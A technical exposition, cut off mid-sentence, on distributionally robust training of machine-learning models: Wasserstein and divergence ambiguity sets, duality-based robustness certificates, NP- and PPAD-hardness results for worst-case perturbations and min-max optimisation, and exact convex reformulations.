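# Training against worst-case data distributions without convexity: why it is hard and how robustness is certified

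## The worst-case training problem and what a certificate is

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when the outcome depends on chance and nobody knows the exact probabilities. The decision-maker writes down a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

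In machine learning, the decision is a choice of model parameters. The data a model is used on can differ from its training data because conditions drift or someone alters the inputs on purpose. Alterations too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image, and researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Robust training looks for parameters that keep the loss low across a neighbourhood of the observed data. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) describes this problem as intractable for deep networks for neighbourhoods of arbitrary size. Much of the research therefore aims for a weaker result, a computable and provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

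### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training starts from a sample of n data points Z1, …, Zn, each usually an input x with a label y. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the point z. Training then solves

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; Z1) + … + ℓ(θ; Zn)].

The average in brackets is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each observed point. Call that distribution Pn. Robust training replaces the single distribution Pn with a set 𝒫 of distributions:

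minimise over θ: sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

Here E_P is the expected value when the data follow P, and "sup" (supremum) is the largest value that this expectation reaches or approaches as P ranges over the ambiguity set 𝒫. For a fixed θ, the supremum is the model's worst-case loss.

The formula can be read as a game in which the trainer chooses θ and a fictitious adversary, having seen θ, picks the distribution. Training involves both choices. Once training ends, θ is fixed, so certifying the model involves only the adversary's choice. Even that is difficult, because the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions.

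### The price of changing a distribution

The usual ambiguity set is a ball around the data, and a ball needs a measure of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance builds one from a transport cost c(z, z0), the cost to the adversary of moving one data point from z0 to z. The cost is never negative, and staying put is free. A transport plan lists how much probability travels from each origin to each destination. The transport cost between two distributions P and Q is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

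W_c(P, Q) = inf over plans M of E_M[c(Z, Z')].

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares this to reshaping one pile of dirt into another with the least effort. If the cost is a distance raised to the power p, the p-th root of W_c is the Wasserstein distance of order p, written W_p.

A small case can be done by hand. Let the sample consist of two points on a line, at 0 and at 1, with probability ½ each. Let the target distribution have probability ½ at 0 and ½ at 3. A plan has one free number t, the probability that stays at 0. The remaining ½ − t goes from 0 to 3, the same amount has to come back from 1 to 0, and t goes from 1 to 3. If the cost is plain distance, the average cost is

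3(½ − t) + 1(½ − t) + 2t = 2 − 2t,

which is smallest at t = ½. The cheapest plan leaves the point at 0 alone and carries the other from 1 to 3, so W_1 = 1. With squared distance the average cost is 9(½ − t) + (½ − t) + 4t = 5 − 6t. The same plan wins, the cost is 2, and W_2 = √2, about 1.41.

Papers differ in their notation for that last step. Sinha and colleagues limit the average cost to ρ, typically with a squared distance as the cost. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues limit the distance W_p to ε. The two balls are the same when ρ = ε^p. In the example above, the target lies on the edge of the ball with ρ = 2, or equivalently ε ≈ 1.41. This difference matters when comparing published radii, because under a squared cost ρ = 0.01 means ε = 0.1, and halving ε divides ρ by four. From here on, ρ is a limit on the average cost and ε is a limit on the distance.

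For classifiers, the adversary should usually be able to change an image but not its label. Sinha and colleagues make the cost infinite whenever the label changes, so the adversary can change only the inputs. The same method can restrict the adversary to one patch of an image.

### Shared budgets and individual limits

When the order p is finite, the constraint limits only an average, so the adversary can move some probability far and leave the rest in place. With the two sample points still at 0 and 1, suppose the model has loss 1 on every input at 3 or beyond and loss 0 below 3, so its loss on the sample is zero. Suppose also that the adversary can move probability an average distance of at most 1. The point at 1 is a distance of 2 from the failure region and the point at 0 is a distance of 3, so the adversary does best to move only the nearer point. That point holds half the probability,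 so moving it gives an average distance of ½ × 2 = 1 and raises the expected loss to ½. If the limit were ½, the adversary could move half of that point's probability, for an expected loss of ¼. It can split a data point this way because it is choosing a distribution.

As p grows, the longest journeys dominate the distance more and more. In the limit p = ∞, as Kuhn and colleagues explain in the 2024 survey, only the largest displacement counts and the amount of probability that makes the journey is irrelevant. A ball of radius ε then lets every point move by up to ε, and no point can borrow from another. The supremum over distributions falls apart into a separate search around each data point:

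sup over P with W_∞(P, Pn) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] = average over i of the largest loss within distance ε of Zi.

With labels held fixed, the right-hand side is the objective of pointwise adversarial training, the standard practical defence, which lets each input move by up to the same fixed distance. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the equality as a lemma and credits it to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a version with a transport distance that acts like W_∞ on inputs and does not allow labels to change.

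In the example, a pointwise limit of ε = 1 lets the two points move no further than 1 and 2, and the worst-case loss stays at zero, whereas the shared budget of the same size gave ½. The pointwise limit never gives a larger worst-case loss than the shared budget at the same ε, because W_p never decreases as p rises. The balls therefore shrink as p rises, and the p = ∞ ball lies inside all the others. An upper bound on the worst-case loss for p = 1 or p = 2 thus also holds for the pointwise adversary with the same ε, but it guards against many distributions that this adversary could never produce. A bound for the pointwise adversary need not hold for p = 1 or p = 2.

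### Balls that only reweight

An f-divergence ball instead limits how much the probabilities of the observed points can change. For each point, let s be the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The f-divergence is the average of f(s) under the old distribution, where f (often written φ) is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence, and f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the two sample points have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 instead of ½ and ½, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4 and the χ²-divergence is 0.36. The calculation doesn't use the points' positions, 0 and 1.

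Under either divergence, the adversary can only reweight inputs already in the sample. Putting any probability at 3 makes the divergence infinite, because the sample has nothing there. So the model that fails from 3 onwards has a worst-case loss of zero over a ball of any radius. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues also criticise Kullback–Leibler balls around a sample for leaving out harmful events that the sample happens not to contain. Reweighting is the natural model when the data contain every type of case and only the proportions may shift, for instance when a hospital's patients grow older. It is a poor model of someone who edits images. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reports that adversarial training is closely linked to Wasserstein balls but has no strong theoretical connection to divergence balls.

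Total variation is a well-known exception to the division between the two families. It is the f-divergence with f(s) = ½|s − 1|, but it is also a transport cost that assigns 1 to any move, regardless of length. Because it remains finite when probability moves to new points, authors who want only reweighting add the condition that the new distribution uses only observed points. In this report, "f-divergence ball" always includes that condition.

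### What "unconstrained" leaves out

The adversary always has a budget. "Unconstrained" describes the model and the loss, about which one assumes no convexity and no other convenient form.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if that line never runs above it. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't global. Training is therefore easier when the loss is convex in θ. The adversary maximises the loss over the input z, so its search is easier when the loss is concave in z. With deep networks, the loss has neither property. Earlier researchers solved the robust problem exactly by converting it into ordinary training with an added penalty, but Sinha and colleagues note that they did so only for a limited class of convex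 losses and costs.

The two gaps are not equally harmful. A poor local minimum in the search over θ gives a worse model than necessary, but we can still ask how robust that model is. If the search over z stops at a local maximum that is not global, it underestimates the worst-case loss, and the model appears more robust than it is.

Without convexity, much of the analysis relies on two weaker properties, a finite Lipschitz constant and smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of distance, in effect its steepest slope. A loss is smooth here if its gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L. Neither property implies the other. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 but is not smooth, because its slope jumps at zero. The function x² is smooth with L = 2, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line because it becomes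 arbitrarily steep. This matters for network design because the popular ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, x), has a kink at zero like |x|.

Finding the worst perturbation of an input to a ReLU network is NP-hard, according to Sinha and colleagues. This means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and it leaves room for bounds that are quick to compute but somewhat too high.

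### Upper bounds, lower bounds and certificates

A certificate is a computable number with a proof that it is at least as large as the worst-case loss. It is more useful the closer it is to the true worst-case loss. For example, if the loss can never exceed 10, then 10 is a valid certificate for every model, but it gives no information about how robust a particular model is.

An attack gives a lower bound on the supremum, because the altered inputs it produces form one distribution in the ambiguity set. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces them by replacing the loss with a linear approximation and taking one step in the direction that increases it most. A strong attack can show that a model is fragile, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may exist. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that adversarial training likewise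 carries no guarantee, even against a single type of adversary with a fixed budget.

An example from the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues illustrates the gap. The sample is a single point at 0, inputs cannot exceed 2, and the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises with slope 1. The adversary can move probability by an average distance of at most 1. An attack that moves the data point as a whole can take it only as far as 1, where the loss is still zero. The true worst case moves half of the probability to 2, for an expected loss of ½. A simple certificate adds the radius times the Lipschitz constant to the loss on the sample and gets 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. This is twice the true worst-case loss, but it is safe to rely on because the certificate is an upper bound, whereas the attack's result of zero misses the risk entirely.

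Sinha and colleagues order three such quantities for a set of test examples. The smallest is the average loss when each example may move at a transport cost of up to ρ. The second is the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. The largest is their certificate, which they derive from a dual formula that penalises transport. Computing the certificate requires solving an inner maximisation, and an approximate solution can give a number below the true bound, so the result may be only an estimate rather than a certificate.

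### The sample and the population

So far the ball has been centred on the empirical distribution Pn of the observed data. The population distribution P0, which generated the data, generally differs from Pn, so a bound for a ball around Pn does not by itself give a bound for a ball around P0.

The average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population loss if the parameters are chosen in advance, but ordinary training chooses them to minimise that average, which makes the estimate too low on average. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. A robust objective evaluated on the training sample needs a correction for the same reason.

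One remedy is to certify a larger ball. If the sample lies within Wasserstein distance δ of the population, then by the triangle inequality the ball of radius ε + δ around the sample contains the ball of radius ε around the population, so a certificate for the larger ball also covers the population ball. However, δ shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. For data with m coordinates, the 2019 tutorial gives a rate of n^(−1/m) for the order-1 Wasserstein distance, and no other distribution on n points can improve on this rate in general. Halving δ therefore takes 2^m times as much data, which is about a million times as much for m = 20, and images have far more coordinates than that.

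Sinha and colleagues instead add an error term to the sample certificate. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the sample, the sum bounds the worst-case loss around the population for all parameters and radii at once. The error term shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n increases, but it grows with t and with the richness of the model class. They concede that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and suggest applying the certificate to a set of test examples instead. That bound needs no statistical correction, but it covers only perturbations of those examples.

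## Why the problem is hard in general

For a fixed model, the worst-case loss is a supremum over infinitely many distributions. An exact duality result replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number, plus one search over inputs for each data point. The searches over inputs are the hard part, and training has to repeat them as the model changes.

### From distributions to single inputs

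The derivation begins by relaxing the adversary's budget. Instead of forbidding an average transport cost above ρ, one charges the adversary a penalty γ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport cost. Starting from a data point z0, the most that the adversary can get after paying is

φ_γ(θ; z0) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) }.

The robust surrogate φ_γ(θ; z0) is a supremum, so ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z0) + γ c(z, z0) for every origin z0 and every destination z.

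Now take any distribution P in the ball of radius ρ around a reference distribution Q, and a transport plan M that turns Q into P at an average cost of at most ρ. Averaging the inequality over the plan gives

E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)] + γ E_M[c] ≤ E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)] + γρ.

This holds for every P in the ball and every γ, so the worst-case loss is at most the smallest value of the right-hand side over all γ. This argument, known as weak duality, does not use convexity. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the argument in a few lines. Certificates depend on it because any value of γ gives a valid upper bound.

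Strong duality adds that the best γ makes the bound exact:

sup over P with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)] }.

Sinha and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1, for continuous losses and costs and any ρ > 0. Their proof rewrites the left-hand side as

sup over P of inf over γ ≥ 0 of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, Q) + γρ }.

For a P inside the ball, the infimum is the expected loss, reached at γ = 0. For a P outside the ball, a large γ drives the expression to minus infinity, so the adversary never chooses such a P. Convex analysis then allows swapping the supremum and the infimum, because the expected loss is linear in P, the transport cost W_c(P, Q) is convex in P, and Q satisfies the constraint strictly (its transport cost is zero). After the swap, γ is fixed while the adversary chooses P, and the data points no longer share a constraint. The adversary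 can therefore move each point independently to its best destination, or arbitrarily close to it, and the average result is E_Q[φ_γ(θ; Z)].

The proof uses convexity in P, which holds however irregular the loss is as a function of the input or the parameters, so the theorem covers deep networks. Blanchet and Murthy do not even require the loss to be continuous. It may jump, provided that it takes the higher value at the jump and has a finite average under Q. Their data points may also be whole random paths instead of vectors.

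The two-point example from the previous section, with data at 0 and 1, a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at 3, and plain distance as the cost, fits their version. The only move worth considering is to 3, so φ_γ is max(0, 1 − 3γ) at the point 0 and max(0, 1 − 2γ) at the point 1. The dual objective is therefore

γρ + ½ max(0, 1 − 3γ) + ½ max(0, 1 − 2γ).

With ρ = 1, it equals 1 at γ = 0, falls to 0.7 at γ = 0.2, stays at ½ from γ = ⅓ to γ = ½, and then rises. The minimum, ½, is the worst-case loss found earlier by moving the nearer point. With ρ = ½, the minimum is ¼, which also matches the earlier answer, and only γ = ½ reaches it. At that value of γ, moving the point at 1 to 3 raises the loss by 1 but adds a penalty of 1. The adversary therefore does equally well moving the point or leaving it, and can move just the fraction of it that uses up the budget.

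Sometimes both sides of the formula are infinite. Suppose the loss is z² and the transport cost is distance. Moving a small probability q over a long distance d has a transport cost of qd but raises the expected loss by roughly qd², which is d times the cost. By making d larger and q smaller, the adversary can raise the expected loss without limit on any positive budget. Blanchet and Murthy conclude that the transport cost should grow at least as fast as the loss.

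When Q is an empirical distribution Pn, E_Q[φ_γ] is an average of n numbers. The dual objective is a convex function of the single variable γ, so it is easy to minimise if φ_γ can be evaluated. The hard part is the inner maximisation needed to evaluate φ_γ, which searches for the z that maximises the loss minus the penalty. The corresponding formula for an f-divergence ball involves no search over inputs.

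### Worst perturbations of a ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves the basic hardness result. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies all the constraints. The problem is in NP because a proposed input can be checked by running the network on it. The proof that it is also NP-hard uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

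The reduction builds a network out of the formula. Each variable becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU unit suffices:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three literals are 0, then y = 0. If at least one is 1, then y = 1, because the ReLU cuts off any excess. The network adds the outputs of all r clauses, and the sum reaches r only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

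But network inputs are real numbers, and nothing so far prevents an input from being ½. To rule this out, Katz and colleagues add a unit that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this requirement still allows x = ½, where both terms are 0 and so their sum is within the permitted range. Setting every variable to ½ would then meet the constraints for every formula, satisfiable or not, since the literals in each clause add up to 1.5. The theorem still holds if the result is instead required to equal ε, which forces x to be exactly 0 or 1.

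Sinha and colleagues apply this to robustness in their Lemma 2, which is about maximising ℓ(θ; z + u) over a box, where each coordinate of the perturbation u has a lower and an upper limit. An algorithm that finds the maximum also determines whether the loss can reach a given level, which by the reduction is enough to solve 3-SAT.

The lemma leaves to Katz and colleagues the step from several output constraints to a single loss, but one can write a suitable loss down. For a formula with k variables and r clauses, let d_j be the distance from the input x_j to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which a few ReLU units can compute. Then set

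F(x) = (y_1 + … + y_r) − r (d_1 + … + d_k).

Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 lowers the clause outputs by at most r (d_1 + … + d_k) in total and makes the subtracted term zero, so F does not decrease. The maximum of F is therefore the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. It equals r if the formula is satisfiable and is at most r − 1 if not.

NP-hardness is a property of infinite families of problems, and one network with one data point is a single problem with a single answer. The lemma's claim that the problem is NP-hard for some θ therefore has to be read as a claim about a family of networks. The reduction provides such a family, with one network for each formula. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method works for all ReLU networks.

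### From a box to a penalty

Sinha and colleagues also cite Lemma 2 for the penalised problem that defines φ_γ, where the adversary faces a penalty on distance instead of a box constraint. They give no separate proof for this case, but F is enough to show that the conclusion holds.

Let the data point be (½, …, ½) and the cost be squared Euclidean distance. Each truth assignment is a corner of the unit cube, at cost k/4 from the data point. The loss is S · F, where S is a number larger than γk/4. If the formula is satisfiable, the adversary can move to a satisfying corner, so φ_γ is at least Sr − γk/4, which is more than S(r − 1). If the formula is not satisfiable, the loss never exceeds S(r − 1), so neither does φ_γ. Computing φ_γ therefore decides 3-SAT. S only has to grow in proportion to k, so the network can still be written down quickly.

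We can use the same data point to prove hardness for the Wasserstein ball. With F as the loss and a budget of ρ = k/4, the adversary can move the point to any corner, and the worst-case loss equals r exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Computing the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball is therefore NP-hard for ReLU networks even with a single data point, and duality moves this difficulty to another part of the problem without removing it.

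This hardness also limits certificates. On these networks the worst-case loss is either r or at most r − 1, so a fast method whose upper bound was always less than 1 above the true loss would tell the two cases apart. Every fast certificate must therefore overshoot by 1 or more on some of these networks, unless every problem in NP can be solved fast.

Multiplying the loss by S has the same effect on the search as dividing γ by S. The problem is therefore hard when the loss changes steeply relative to the penalty on movement. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the inner problem becomes concave, which is the basis of training with a fixed γ. This argument does not apply to ReLU networks, which have kinks.

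Smooth units, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU) that Sinha and colleagues recommend, do not by themselves make the problem easy. An ELU outputs x for positive x and e^x − 1 for negative x. Multiplying its input by a large number β and dividing its output by β gives a function that differs from a ReLU by less than 1/β. An ELU network can therefore approximate the network for F, and because satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by a whole unit of loss, a close enough approximation preserves the hardness. The curvature of the approximation grows with β, and so does the γ needed to make its inner problem concave. The difficulty therefore depends on how large γ is relative to the curvature.

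### Nonconvexity in the parameters

The search over θ is difficult even without an adversary, because the loss need not be convex in θ. Consider a network that multiplies its input by θ1 and then by θ2, and suppose that it should reproduce its input. On the input 1, the squared error is (θ1θ2 − 1)². This error is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the network's output unchanged, and every network with layers has symmetries of this kind.

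The adversary does not add any nonconvexity in θ. If the loss is convex in θ for each input, then so is its expected value under each distribution. The robust objective is the supremum of these expected values, so it is convex in θ too.

Ordinary training gets around this by accepting less than a global minimum. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) explains that for an L-smooth function with values between −B and B, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to BL/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Each step lowers the function unless the point is already nearly a local minimum, and the function cannot fall below −B, so the descent has to end.

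### Training as two searches at once

Robust training could also use gradient descent if the inner maximum could be computed at each step, because the worst-case loss would then be an ordinary function of θ. When the inner problem can't be solved, a natural substitute is to alternate gradient descent steps in θ with gradient ascent steps in the perturbation. This loses the guarantee of progress, since the ascent steps can undo what the descent steps achieved.

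It isn't obvious where such a procedure should end. One candidate is an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither the trainer nor the adversary gains by moving alone, but an equilibrium need not exist. Daskalakis and colleagues show this with an example in which the trainer chooses x and the adversary chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². Whenever x and y differ, the trainer can lower the loss by moving x to y, and once they are equal, the adversary can raise it by moving y away.

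The robust choice still exists. It is x = ½, with a worst-case loss of ¼. If the adversary may randomise, there is also an equilibrium, in which y is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each and x = ½ is the best reply. The distributional version of the problem includes this randomisation because the adversary chooses a distribution. But a method that keeps one perturbed copy of each data point and updates it by gradient steps corresponds to the game without randomisation. Hardness results about equilibria apply to such methods but do not directly concern the minimum of the worst-case loss.

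Since exact equilibria may not exist, Daskalakis and colleagues study approximate local ones. A pair (x, y) qualifies if the minimising player cannot lower the function f by ε or more by moving x a distance of at most δ, and the maximising player cannot raise it by ε or more by moving y that far. For a function with Lipschitz constant G and smoothness L, the difficulty depends on δ:

- If δ < ε/G, every feasible pair qualifies, because the function cannot change by ε over such a short distance.
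- If δ < √(2ε/L), a solution always exists. The proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map of a closed, bounded convex set into itself leaves some point where it is, to one joint step of gradient descent in x and ascent in y.
- If δ is comparable to the size of the whole domain, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, even for a constant ε.

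Their main theorem is that finding a solution in the middle case, excluding the very small δ for which every pair qualifies, is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, by an argument like Brouwer's, but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. They also prove, without relying on unproved assumptions about complexity classes, that an algorithm that can only query values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and the dimension d.

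The 2020 theorem alone does not show that adversarial training is hard. Its proof relies on constraints that couple the players, so that the adversary's allowed moves depend on the trainer's choice. In robust training, the allowed perturbations do not depend on θ, and the feasible set is a product of one set for each player. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) points out that the coupling is important, because the 2020 query bound holds even for functions that are concave in y, which need only polynomially many queries under product constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) goes further and proves PPAD-hardness even for bilinear functions when the players have different constraints.

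The gap closed only in 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding local min-max points is PPAD-hard with product constraints, including over the hypercube, where each variable ranges freely between 0 and 1. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* shows that the number of queries needed over the same domain is exponential in 1/ε or d. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove PPAD-hardness even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that the two-dimensional case is hard for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD.

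These theorems rule out a method that finds local equilibria quickly for every smooth function. They do not rule one out for functions that are concave in the adversary's variable, which is why many robust training methods try to make the inner problem concave.

### Regret is hard even for simple convex losses

The problem can be hard even without neural networks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) keeps the Wasserstein ball and a simple convex loss but changes what the adversary maximises.

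Guarding against the worst-case loss can be too cautious, which motivates Fiechtner and Blanchet's work. In their example, a newsvendor buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, and demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. From a sample of 1,000 points, ordinary optimisation gives an order of 116.60 papers. Robust optimisation over an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 10 gives 111.54, although an unsold paper costs little and a missed sale costs a lot. They find that the larger order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the ball.

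They therefore minimise the worst-case regret,

R(θ) = sup over P in the ball of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − inf over β of E_P[ℓ(β; Z)] },

where β is the decision that someone who knew P would make. Take a loss that is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, each with a constant added (a max-affine loss). Its ordinary worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball is tractable. Evaluating R(θ) is NP-hard, already for the order-1 distance with the sum of absolute coordinate differences as the underlying distance, and even when the loss contains no products of decision and data.

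The extra difficulty comes from taking the supremum over β as well as P. For a fixed β, the problem is a worst-case expectation of ℓ(θ; Z) − ℓ(β; Z) over P. This worst-case value is in general not concave in β, so a search over β can stall at a local maximum. R is still convex in θ whenever the loss is. As with ReLU networks, the hard part is evaluating the objective at a given θ.

The problem is still easy in some cases. For the newsvendor problem with one product, the function of β is concave on each side of θ, so two one-dimensional searches give the regret. For strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more, the ordinary minimiser also minimises the worst-case regret at every radius, so we can find it without evaluating R.

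### Constructed networks and trained networks

All of these proofs construct their hard cases. The network for F encodes a logical formula in its weights, and its loss peaks at every satisfying assignment. There is no particular reason to expect training on photographs to produce such a network. An algorithm could be fast on every network anyone has trained, or slow on most of them, and either would be consistent with NP-hardness.

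Katz and colleagues presented a verification program, Reluplex, together with their hardness proof. Once we know which ReLU units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear and linear programming can handle it. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 possible combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex fixes a unit's state only when the search cannot continue otherwise, and many units never need this. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units, and proved several properties of them, including that small perturbations of certain inputs leave the advice to the pilot unchanged. Earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. We cannot infer from these 2017 results on small networks how the effort grows with size.

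For the penalised problem, Sinha and colleagues measured more directly how often the inner problem is strongly concave. They trained a small convolutional network with ELU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using a penalty of γ = 0.04 times the average length of an image vector. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation for those images. When they halved the penalty, which allows larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They had trained the network against this kind of adversary, which tends to flatten the loss around the data, so strong concavity might fail more often for an ordinarily trained network. Their suggested check is also approximate, because it computes the curvature only at each training point, which does not prove that the function is concave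 everywhere the adversary might go.

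## Convex losses for which the problem can be solved exactly

Duality reduces the worst-case problem to one search over inputs for each data point. In the cases that researchers have solved exactly, this search is easy because of the loss's shape as a function of the input z. Convexity in the parameters θ is a separate property that makes training easier.

A model's loss can be convex in the input x but not in the weights θ, or the reverse. For example, the network from the previous section multiplies its input by θ1 and then by θ2, so its absolute error, |θ1θ2x − y|, is convex in x but not in θ. If the adversary can't change y, the worst-case loss over an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the average loss plus ε|θ1θ2|, by a result explained below. This is easy to compute, so the model is easy to certify, but training it is still a non-convex problem. If a model instead adds up fixed,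 jagged functions of the input with weights θ, its absolute error is convex in θ but jagged in x, which makes the worst-case inputs hard to find.

### Maxima of concave functions

Early methods for computing the worst-case loss searched over discrete distributions with a fixed number of points, which is a finite but nonconvex problem. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note that this search took considerable computation and might still miss the global optimum. They show that a convex program suffices when the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions ℓ_1, …, ℓ_J, each concave in z, and the allowed inputs form a closed convex set Ξ.

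In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues give the program for every order p. For p = 1, the worst-case loss is the minimum of

γε + (1/n) · (s_1 + … + s_n)

over γ ≥ 0, numbers s_i and vectors u_ij and v_ij, subject to two conditions for every data point i and every piece j:

[−ℓ_j]\*(u_ij − v_ij) + σ_Ξ(v_ij) − u_ij · Z_i ≤ s_i,

‖u_ij‖\_\* ≤ γ.

The term γε is the penalty for using the adversary's whole budget, and s_i is an upper bound on the robust surrogate at the data point Z_i. The conjugate [−ℓ_j]\*(w) is the largest value of w · z + ℓ_j(z) over all z. The support function σ_Ξ(v) is the largest value of v · z over the allowed inputs, and it enforces the limits on the inputs in the program. The dual norm ‖u‖\_\* is the largest value of u · d over displacements d of length 1. Keeping it below γ ensures that the linear term u · d never outweighs the transport penalty.

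The value s_i bounds the surrogate because, for any allowed input z, the sum of the conjugate and the support function is at least ℓ_j(z) + u_ij · z. Subtracting u_ij · Z_i leaves ℓ_j(z) + u_ij · (z − Z_i), which is at least ℓ_j(z) − γ‖z − Z_i‖. This argument doesn't use concavity, so any values that satisfy the conditions give a valid certificate. Concavity makes the best certificate exact, because every local maximum of a concave piece minus a convex transport cost is global, and a suitable tilt matches that maximum.

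The tutorial's example with a single data point at 0, inputs of at most 2 and the loss max(0, z − 1) can be solved by hand. For the piece z − 1, the conjugate is −1 when the tilt is −1 and infinite otherwise, so v = u + 1. The support function is 2v for v ≥ 0, and the condition becomes 2u + 1 ≤ s. The best choice is u = −γ, which gives s ≥ 1 − 2γ. The zero piece only requires s ≥ 0. With ε = 1, the objective is therefore γ + max(0, 1 − 2γ), and its minimum is ½, the true worst-case loss.

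For p = 2, the bound on ‖u_ij‖\_\* disappears and the left-hand side of the other condition gains the term ‖u_ij‖\_\*²/(4γ). For p = ∞, the extra term should be ε‖u_ij‖\_\*, but the tutorial omits the factor ε, which would make the worst-case loss the same at every radius. Letting γ vary with p as p → ∞ restores the factor.

A companion program finds the worst distribution by splitting each data point into at most J parts, one for each piece of the loss, and moving each part separately. If the loss is a single concave function, the data points don't need to be split, and an attack that moves whole points within the shared budget finds the exact worst case.

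The program is often linear if the transport distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes or the largest of them. As examples, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn list losses that are maxima or minima of finitely many linear functions, each with a constant added, and losses that equal 1 inside a closed region with flat sides and 0 outside. For losses of the last kind, such as the earlier example of a model that fails from 3 onwards, the worst-case loss is the highest probability of failure.

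Training can use the same program if every piece ℓ_j is convex in θ for each fixed z. The conjugate is then jointly convex in θ and the tilt, so one can minimise over θ, γ and the other variables at once.

The program grows with the number of pieces. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels and ten pieces, the vectors u_ij and v_ij together have 15.7 million entries. A maximum of enough concave functions approximates any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, so Kuhn and colleagues call the assumption of concave pieces unrestrictive. But the number of functions needed can be very large. On the interval from 0 to 1, five tangent lines approximate z² to within 0.01. On the ten-dimensional unit cube, approximating the squared length of z from below to the same accuracy takes at least 3.9 billion concave functions, because each can be that accurate only on a region at most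 0.2 across.

### Convex losses on an unbounded input space

For a loss that is convex in z, the adversary has to maximise a convex function, which normally has many local maxima. One case is nevertheless simple. If p = 1 and the inputs can be any vectors at all, then, as Kuhn and colleagues report,
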